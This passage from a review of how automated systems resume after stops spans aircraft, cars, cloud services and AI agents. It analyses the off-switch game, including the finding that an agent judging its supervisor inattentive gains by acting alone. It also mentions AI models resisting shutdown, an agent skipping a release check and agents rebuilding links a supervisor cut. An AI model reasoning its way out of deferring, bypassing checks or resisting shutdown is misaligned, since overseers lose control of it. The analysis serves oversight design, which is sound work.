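Stopping an agent does not always leave things in a safe state. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the example of a user's agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor correctly ends the process. The user loses the deposit and gets an error message. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching an undo action to the permission, so that the authority to pay would come with a way to compensate for a failure. They also hypothesize that easy recovery would tempt developers to weaken their first checks.

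*D* therefore includes whatever a half-finished task has already spent, which is a reason to let some agents resume quickly. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, sets out a rule for doing so without a person. Before each action, the system works out from current information whether the agent has the authority to act. There are three possible results:

- **Execute:** The information is complete and the action is allowed.
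- **Deny:** The information is complete and the action is not allowed.
- **Halt:** The information is missing, too uncertain or inconsistent, so the system cannot tell.

A bank transfer might depend on the recipient's account status, a payment limit and a risk indicator. If the uncertainty about the risk indicator is 0.35 and the maximum allowed is 0.2, the system halts and looks for better information. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.1, the transfer can go ahead automatically. The rule prevents an agent from acting on an outdated approval, the kind of mistake that started the AWS outage of October 2025.

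Fernandez proves that a halted system will eventually reach a decision if the missing information becomes available in finite time, the checks finish, and conditions stay stable long enough to complete them. The decision may be a refusal. If the information never arrives, the agent may wait forever, and if conditions keep changing, it may alternate between halting and acting. The proof does not cover whether the designers listed the right information. Nobody has yet reported a test of the rule in a working system.

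The larger difficulty is that missing information, rather than a person's order, triggers these halts. Suppose a supervisor stops the agent because its transfers look suspicious, but the list of required information contains only the account, the limit and the risk indicator. All three are in order, so the system would authorise the next transfer. Designers could add a latch to the rule by requiring a fourth item, confirmation that no stop order is in force, which only a named person could change.

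Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a much slower return for robots. They treat withdrawing a robot's authority and stopping its movement as separate decisions, because a robot that is lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair must first bring the patient to a supported position. A robot that has lost some or all of its authority regains it in stages:

1. In shadow mode, the robot plans its actions, but a person confirms every consequential one before it happens.
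2. It then works through a trial period under full human supervision.
3. Auditors examine the record, the cause of the problem and the repair before anyone restores authority.
4. If the robot's authorisation was revoked outright, it must also pass its full certification again.

Restrictions take effect automatically, but a human must confirm any expansion of authority. Eide and Holt argue that the procedure for reinstatement must be as clear as the procedure for suspension, because operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

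| | Fernandez | Eide and Holt |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for losing authority | Missing, uncertain or inconsistent information | Behaviour outside the certified range, or a safety breach |
| Who permits the return | Software, when it can establish authority again | People, after a trial and an audit |
| What must hold | The information arrives, and the list of what to check is right | The certified baseline is sound, the monitoring is intact and qualified people are available |
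| Evidence so far | Proofs about a model | None from real or simulated operation |

Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have no data for setting the thresholds that trigger a restriction. Their first stage also relies on people confirming one action after another, the task Anthropic's testers did so badly. This stage might work better with a few large decisions per shift than with hundreds of small ones.

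An audit also needs a usable record of what the agent did. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 with agents in live use let them take high-risk actions without a person, but only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI, and 11 admitted they could not fully reconstruct what agents had done. If this very small sample is at all typical, many companies could stop an agent but would struggle to judge whether to restart it.

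### The off-switch game

The rules described so far are meant to force an agent to stay stopped. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) when an agent would choose to leave the decision to a person. In their model, the agent's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

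Let *U* be the action's value to the person, which the agent does not know. Acting is worth the expected value E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed, rational person would allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off.

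Suppose a repair agent finds a broken link. It estimates an 80% chance that the link failed by accident, in which case rebuilding it is worth 10, and a 20% chance that a supervisor cut it, in which case rebuilding it is worth −30.

- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect supervisor is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is worth 6 more than acting only because the supervisor sometimes says no. The agent's reason to defer therefore depends on its uncertainty about why the link failed. If it were certain that the failure was an accident, acting and deferring would both be worth 10.

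Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose the supervisor rejects 5% of sound repairs and catches a share *r* of the bad ones. Deferring to the supervisor is then worth 0.95 × 8 − (1 − *r*) × 6.

| Supervisor | Value of deferring | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Catches half of bad repairs | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Catches 5%, like the testers after 50 prompts | 1.9 | 2.0 |

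With the last supervisor, the agent does better by acting alone. This follows from the decision model's gate inequality, where 6*r* is the harm the supervisor prevents and 0.4 is the loss from wrongful refusals. Any loss from waiting would make acting alone better at higher values of *r* too.

This result is a problem for the person's safety because, in the game, the agent makes the calculation. An agent that correctly judged its supervisor to be inattentive would have a reason to stop asking. Its estimate of a 20% chance may also be wrong, and an overconfident agent has little reason to defer to anyone. An enforced gate does not depend on the agent's opinion of the reviewer. The game also assumes that the agent wants only what is good for the person. Designers can't rely on that assumption, because researchers have found that AI models sometimes resist being shut down.

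### Current law and a possible rule for agents

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand and monitor it, override its output and decide not to use it. They must also be able to stop it by a procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (quoted in Eide and Holt).

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that repairs an ordinary company's servers may fall into neither group.

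Article 14 also covers stopping a system but includes little about restarting it. The Machinery Regulation goes further by generally requiring a deliberate human act before a machine restarts. The AI Act does require overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but this is a modest safeguard, given that Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and most still approved the dangerous command.

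Developers could also give their agents a rule to let a task fail if the only way to finish it is to get around a restriction. This would clearly forbid the agent in Anthropic's log from skipping the release check. It would not stop the repair agent from rebuilding the relay, because that agent has no indication that it is getting around a restriction. For the rule to work there, the agent has to receive the supervisor's cut as an order that identifies who gave it and includes a way to check whether it still applies.

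## What the cases share, where they differ, and the designs that follow

A repair agent that finds a dead link cannot tell whether the link broke or a supervisor cut it. In most of the nine cases, the system that resumed lacked similar information. The cases differ in whether a person had that information, how long the system could wait for it, and whether anyone could undo a mistaken resumption.

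| Case | What triggered the return | Did independent evidence show that the fault had gone? | Could people undo a wrong return? | How long could the system safely wait? | What could a person know that the machine did not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | A sensor detected that the fault had cleared | It had gone, but nothing checked for a worker | No | Indefinitely | Whether anyone was inside |
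| Power lines | A timer ran out | No, the recloser found out by trying | They could cut the power again, but not undo a fire | Hours, at a cost to customers | Whether a wire was down |
| Air France 447 | Two airspeed readings agreed | No, ice could affect all the probes | Yes, by switching off the bars | The rest of the flight | That the aircraft should not be climbing |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots released the trim switches | No, there was one sensor | At first, by trimming back | The rest of the flight | That they were trimming to stop it |
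| Spacecraft | On-board fault rules | Partly: Hitomi's last fallback had a real Sun sensor but wrong thruster settings | No | Days in cruise, minutes in a flyby | The cause of the fault, if in contact |
| Insulin pumps | A finger prick, or the return of sensor readings | Only with the finger prick | No, but the pump can limit each dose | Hours, with poorer glucose control | Symptoms and a blood reading |
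| Cloud computing | A passed health check, or a vote among programs | Often not | Usually, unless data had diverged | Seconds to days, depending on spare equipment | Sometimes the wider cause |
| Driverless cars | A rule for after a collision, or remote approval | Not after the Cruise collision | Not once someone was hurt | Seconds to minutes, depending on traffic | That the car had run someone over |
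| AI agents | A broken link or a blocked step | No, readings don't show why a link is down | Sometimes, though a deleted system may take hours to rebuild | Often hours | Whether someone had ordered the stop |

When a wrong return to operation can do permanent harm and waiting costs little, as with most factory machines, the decision model favours requiring human approval for almost any realistic numbers. The choice is harder when a wrong return and a long wait can both do permanent harm, as with a robotaxi after a collision or a spacecraft during a flyby. Designers of these systems have to rely mainly on measures taken in advance to make the return less dangerous or the wait shorter.

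Independent evidence is rare because a function usually checks for the fault with the sensors it already has, which may be the ones that failed. Even good evidence that the fault has cleared does not show that resuming is safe. At the ice cream plant, and during the longest return on Air France 447, the original fault had gone but resuming was still dangerous.

Some of what people know is about physical conditions, such as whether a worker is in the cell or a wire is on the ground. Engineers can often give the machine this information with another light curtain or a line sensor, which leaves the person less to add. Other information is about what somebody wants, which more sensors do not supply. A pilot trimming against MCAS and a supervisor cutting a relay both needed a way to tell the system to stay off.

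People may also get the information too late. Cruise's remote staff connected when the car was already moving, and Hitomi's data showed the wrong orientation while nobody was monitoring it. The last column of the table therefore shows the most that review could have achieved.

### How returns go wrong

Designers most often prepare for a *false sign that the fault has cleared*, as when two iced-up airspeed probes agree. A more accurate sensor may solve this problem, but not a case like the palletizer's, where the reading was correct.

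In some cases, the system *misreads a human act as permission* when the person did it for another purpose. Releasing a trim switch re-armed MCAS, and straightening a pallet started a hoist. Anthropic's classifier similarly mistook a loosely worded request for consent to a destructive command. A separate reset control prevents this in a machine, while a person giving an agent permission has to specify the action it covers.

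In an *unannounced change of mode*, a function comes back doing something different. The flight director bars on Air France 447 returned with a new target, which only a line of text showed. The pilots might have noticed that guidance was back without noticing that it had changed.

*Repetition without limit* turns a tolerable error into a disaster when the damage from each attempt accumulates. MCAS repeatedly added nose-down trim, a recloser adds heat to dry grass, and retries add work to an overloaded server. Even a fixed limit on attempts may be too high, as it was on Black Saturday.

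*Many units returning together* can cause harm even when each unit's decision is sensible. Solar inverters and AWS's server leases are both examples. The problem is easy to miss in testing because a device tested alone will pass.

The remaining failure is a *review step that is overloaded or routine*. Waymo's staff received too many requests at once, while Anthropic's testers received a steady flow of mostly harmless ones. Adding reviewers would ease the overload but wouldn't make the work less routine, and reviewers might check less carefully if each assumed that another was checking.

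The worst accidents combined several of these failures. On the 737 MAX, a false reading, a misread switch and unlimited repetition had to coincide, and Boeing's redesign addresses each separately.

### What each design prevents and costs

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch | A restart as soon as the triggering condition goes | Someone has to release it | Nuisance stops lead people to bypass it |
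| Dwell time | A return during a brief recovery | A delay after every fault | The error is steady, or many units count down together |
| Independent check | A return on false evidence | Another sensor, and extra stops when the two disagree | Both checks share a weakness, or neither measures the hazard |
| Capped attempts with lockout | Endless repetition | A longer outage if one more attempt would have worked | One attempt is already too harmful, or faults come too far apart to count |
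| Staged return | A sudden surge of load or power | A slower recovery | The fault appears only at full load |
| Phase-dependent permission | Using a rule in conditions it does not suit | Planning and rehearsal for each phase | The phase ends but the permission does not |
| Visible announcement of the new mode | An unnoticed change of mode | Some of the person's attention | The person is looking elsewhere, or sees what they expect |
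| Record for later audit | The same failure happening again | Storage and reading time | Nobody reads it, or it omits the deciding fact |
| Tested way to inhibit the automation | Automation that keeps doing harm | Useful functions stop too, and people have to do their work | The switch depends on the broken system, or cuts off something people need |

Lengthening a *dwell time* has diminishing returns. Suppose that false recoveries last 30 seconds on average and end at random. A one-minute wait would let about 14% of them through (e⁻²), and a two-minute wait about 2% (e⁻⁴). A third minute would stop very few more but add as much delay as the first. Dwell times do not help when a sensor is wrong all day.

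*Independent checks* are more useful, provided they are truly independent. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of persistent faults. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of the faults escape both. But if half of the first check's misses have a cause that also defeats the second, at least 5% of the faults still go undetected, and a third copy would barely help. A different kind of measurement is therefore better than another copy of the same one. For example, a blood meter can reveal a faulty glucose sensor, and an airspeed estimate based on the angle of attack can reveal iced-up airspeed probes.

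A *cap* works best when it limits whatever does the damage. On a power line, the damage depends mostly on how long the arc lasts, so three quick attempts may do less harm than one slow one. With MCAS it depended on the total movement of the stabilizer, and in a data centre it depends on the share of servers that software has removed. Counting attempts is simpler but measures the harm only indirectly.

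*Staged return* also lets operators choose what comes back first. During the 2025 outage, AWS was short of capacity for Lambda, which runs customers' code on request. Its engineers held back jobs that could wait so that requests needing an immediate answer could go through. They then gradually eased the limits and processed the backlog. The inverter rules offer no such choice because they apply equally to every household's panels.

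*Phase-dependent permission* is the only design in the table that deliberately lets automation take more risk at certain times. The permission needs to end automatically in case everyone forgets about it, as with the timer on New Horizons. Leaving cautious settings on too long does less harm, but still some, as when PG&E's fire settings stay on after rain.

*Announcements* matter most in systems that act before anyone has agreed. Pilots' automation typically does this and then informs them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But Olson says pilots mostly look at displays to confirm what they expect, so they tend to miss anything else the automation has done. On some aircraft, changing the landing runway also deletes all the altitude limits programmed for the descent, which pilots do not expect and often do not check for. In one simulator study he cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots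 who opened the page with the relevant information still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. An announcement should therefore lead with what has changed since the function left, and put the rest elsewhere.

A *record* is useful only if it exists when something goes wrong. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, therefore prohibits the system from switching on unless its data recorder is working. Investigators need the recorder's log of interactions between the system and the driver to work out which of them had control.

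An *inhibit switch* is of little use if it does not cover the situation people are in. At Nagoya, the crew pushed against the A300's autopilot on the controls, but the design did not let them override it that way. On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches worked but also removed the electric trim that the Ethiopian crew needed. A realistic test should continue after the automation stops, until people have completed the job by hand.

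### Positive transfer of control

Pilots have a procedure for a related problem, which is making sure that exactly one person is flying. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends three spoken steps:

1. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls."
2. The other pilot replies, "I have the flight controls."
3. The first pilot repeats, "You have the flight controls."

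The FAA also recommends visually checking that the other person has the controls. It introduced the guidance after numerous accidents in which pilots, particularly students and instructors, misunderstood or failed to say who was in control. A student handing back control must keep flying until the instructor has accepted it, so someone is still flying the aircraft if a message goes unheard.

The exception to this procedure is that, when necessary, an instructor takes the controls and calmly announces it without waiting for the student's agreement. Han and Boyle's proposed rule for AI agents has the same asymmetry between restricting and restoring.

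Eric Geiselman and colleagues proposed in 2013 that autopilots follow the procedure crews use to hand over control. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, explains that they studied two 2009 crashes, Air France 447 and a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo. They compared a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up his hands and blurting out "Your plane!" US rules require a warning after the autopilot has shut off, but the researchers wanted the warning to come first and the receiving pilot to acknowledge having taken control.

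Their proposal is for when automation disengages, but it would also work well for re-engaging it. The function would offer to resume, the pilot would accept, and the function would confirm that it was active. The offer would also have to name the mode and the target, since "flight director available" alone would not have told the crew of Air France 447 that the flight director was calling for a climb. AVweb's *Autopilot Automation* reports that, according to the same researchers, modern cockpits do not indicate clearly enough whether the autopilot is holding a heading or following a navigation track. A pilot could easily accept the wrong one, since these are two of the autopilot's most common modes.

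An autopilot can wait for the pilot to acknowledge a handover only if it can keep flying in the meantime. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected because it had lost the data it needed. Positive transfer of control therefore requires the automation to keep working in some reduced form, such as the level-flight mode that Airbus has since developed. This problem does not arise when an automated function returns, because the person already has control and can keep it until they agree to hand it back.

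#### Positive transfer in cars

Regulation 157 applies much of this procedure to driving. When the lane keeping system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. It normally hands over control only once the driver is holding the wheel and the system has confirmed that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. Drivers can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds before it begins its stopping manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

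The 2023 text also says that when lane keeping switches off, no other function that continuously steers or controls speed may take over automatically. This avoids the confusion of returning only part of the control to the driver. A steering aid may still fade out gradually while the driver gets used to the wheel, and emergency functions such as automatic braking stay available.

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver has to do. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers taking over from automation, reports that across ten studies, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average and researchers recommended allowing 6 seconds more. The total of 8.65 seconds is within the regulation's ten, but individual recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

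Drivers also find it easier to take the wheel than to understand the traffic. One study in the review found that drivers given seven seconds' warning still had poor awareness of their situation. But drivers may mistake much longer warnings for false alarms.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted global rules for automated driving, which require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems (UN News, 2026). According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary, a system that relies on a fallback user must check that the user is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

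#### Does asking for consent help?

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared switching tasks between pilot and software with and without the pilot's consent. In a simulation, 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. The software could take over a task when it estimated that a pilot's workload was too high, and give one back when the workload was low.

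In some sessions the software only suggested the change and the aviator decided, while in others it made the change itself and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it. Half the sessions of each type had a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to test what the aviators knew. The first four rows below are scores from 0 to 1, and the last two are scores out of 100 for performance on the radio job.

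| Measure | Automatic switching | Switching by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation, no panel | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Understanding of the situation, with panel | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Noticing current readings, no panel | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Noticing current readings, with panel | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Radio performance, no panel | 48 | 62 |
| Radio performance, with panel | 41 | 77 |

Consent clearly improved understanding and had no significant effect on workload overall. Scores for noticing current readings were lower, perhaps because the suggestions drew attention away from them. Vogl and colleagues recommend consent as the default and forced switching only for emergencies.

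The benefit for understanding is probably real, but the test favoured consent. One question was which jobs had been automated during the session, and people remember that more easily if they pressed the switch themselves. The aviators also couldn't take a job back in the automatic sessions, so the study can't separate the benefit of being asked from that of being able to say no. An automatic change that the aviator could reverse might have worked nearly as well as asking for consent.

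The study's conclusion about the panel is less convincing. Vogl and colleagues write that the panel raised workload, and they recommend hiding it in busy phases. But on average, aviators multitasked more efficiently with the panel (0.76 and 0.83, against 0.62 and 0.64 without it) and were better at predicting what would happen next. These results are not a good reason to hide an automated function's reasoning from the person who has to approve its return to operation.

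None of this shows that people refuse bad proposals. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested that more directly in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents, each with a conflict hidden either in air traffic control's instruction or in the way the automation proposed to carry it out. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

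Requiring a person to acknowledge a recovery therefore seems to help them notice it more than it helps them judge whether it is right. This would suit the returning flight director, where the main danger was that nobody noticed what had changed. It would do little to prevent a faulty restart when everything the person can see looks right.

### Approval, veto or audit

A veto falls between approval and audit. The system announces that it will resume, counts down, and proceeds unless someone objects. A system that requires approval would stay stopped if nobody responded.

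The decision model can compare approval with a veto. Let *a* be the chance that someone examines the request before the countdown ends. If that person catches the same share *r* of bad restorations, the veto catches only *ar*. Approval is then worth its extra waiting cost when

(1 − *a*)*rqH* > the extra cost of waiting.

In the earlier example, *rqH* was 10,000. If someone looks in time in 30% of cases, the veto prevents 3,000 of harm on average and approval prevents another 7,000. If someone is always watching, waiting for approval beyond the countdown prevents no further harm.

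A countdown should therefore be long enough for a person to find out what has happened before deciding whether to object. GitHub's engineers needed ten minutes to see how their databases had changed, so a one-minute window to veto the switch between coasts would have allowed almost no review. A longer countdown does not remove the dilemma Dekker and Woods describe over when to object. If the system has a safe state, the countdown can end in a stop instead of going ahead with the automatic action, as when a car stops because its driver has ignored a request to take over.

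An action can become unsafe after it has been approved. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested software that supervises robots from outside the AI agent controlling them. In 1,000 simulated trials, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and other methods that check actions beforehand did equally well. It did better than they did when conditions changed during an action. With monitoring, 22.2% of the actions that had become unsafe continued, compared with all of them without it. The software then recovered successfully in 90.7% of cases. These results come from simulations, but they suggest that even a well-reviewed return needs a way to be stopped if conditions change.

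Audit suits frequent faults with small consequences. At 20 repairs an hour, roughly the fault rate in ByteDance's training clusters, a reviewer who samples one repair in 20 would read 24 a day. A type of error that affects one repair in 200 would appear in that sample about every eight days. That delay is acceptable when the error is an unnecessary port restart, but far too long when a car drags a pedestrian. Reviewers can find problems sooner by also reading every lockout and every repeated repair.

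Most of the nine cases need different forms of review in different circumstances.

| Case | Review that suits it |
|---|---|
| Factory machines | Approval by someone who can check the danger zone; audit where nobody can get in |
| Power lines | Audit on ordinary days; approval after a patrol in high fire danger |
| Air France 447's flight guidance | Approval of a named mode and target |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Audit of a single activation; no return in flight after the sensors disagree |
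| Spacecraft | Approval during cruise; approval in advance for a flyby |
| Insulin pumps | Veto while the user is awake, with small doses and an audit for returns overnight; a finger prick when there is evidence against the sensor |
| Cloud computing | Audit of routine repairs; approval to move databases between regions |
| Driverless cars | Approval after a collision; one decision for the whole fleet in a blackout |
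| AI agents | Audit of repairs that are easy to undo; approval to restart anything a person stopped |

A veto suits the insulin pump best because the person who can object is wearing it, and sensible dose limits keep most mistakes small. If the user is asleep, the countdown runs out and automation resumes, which is usually better than leaving the pump on a fixed programme until morning. A veto is a poor fit for a robotaxi that has just hit someone, because its remote staff may not connect before the countdown ends.

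New Horizons' engineers knew which automatic responses they were approving in advance, but a user who lets an AI agent run any shell command without asking approves its repairs without knowing what they will be. Advance approval should list the permitted actions, expire on a set date, and end immediately if anyone orders a stop.
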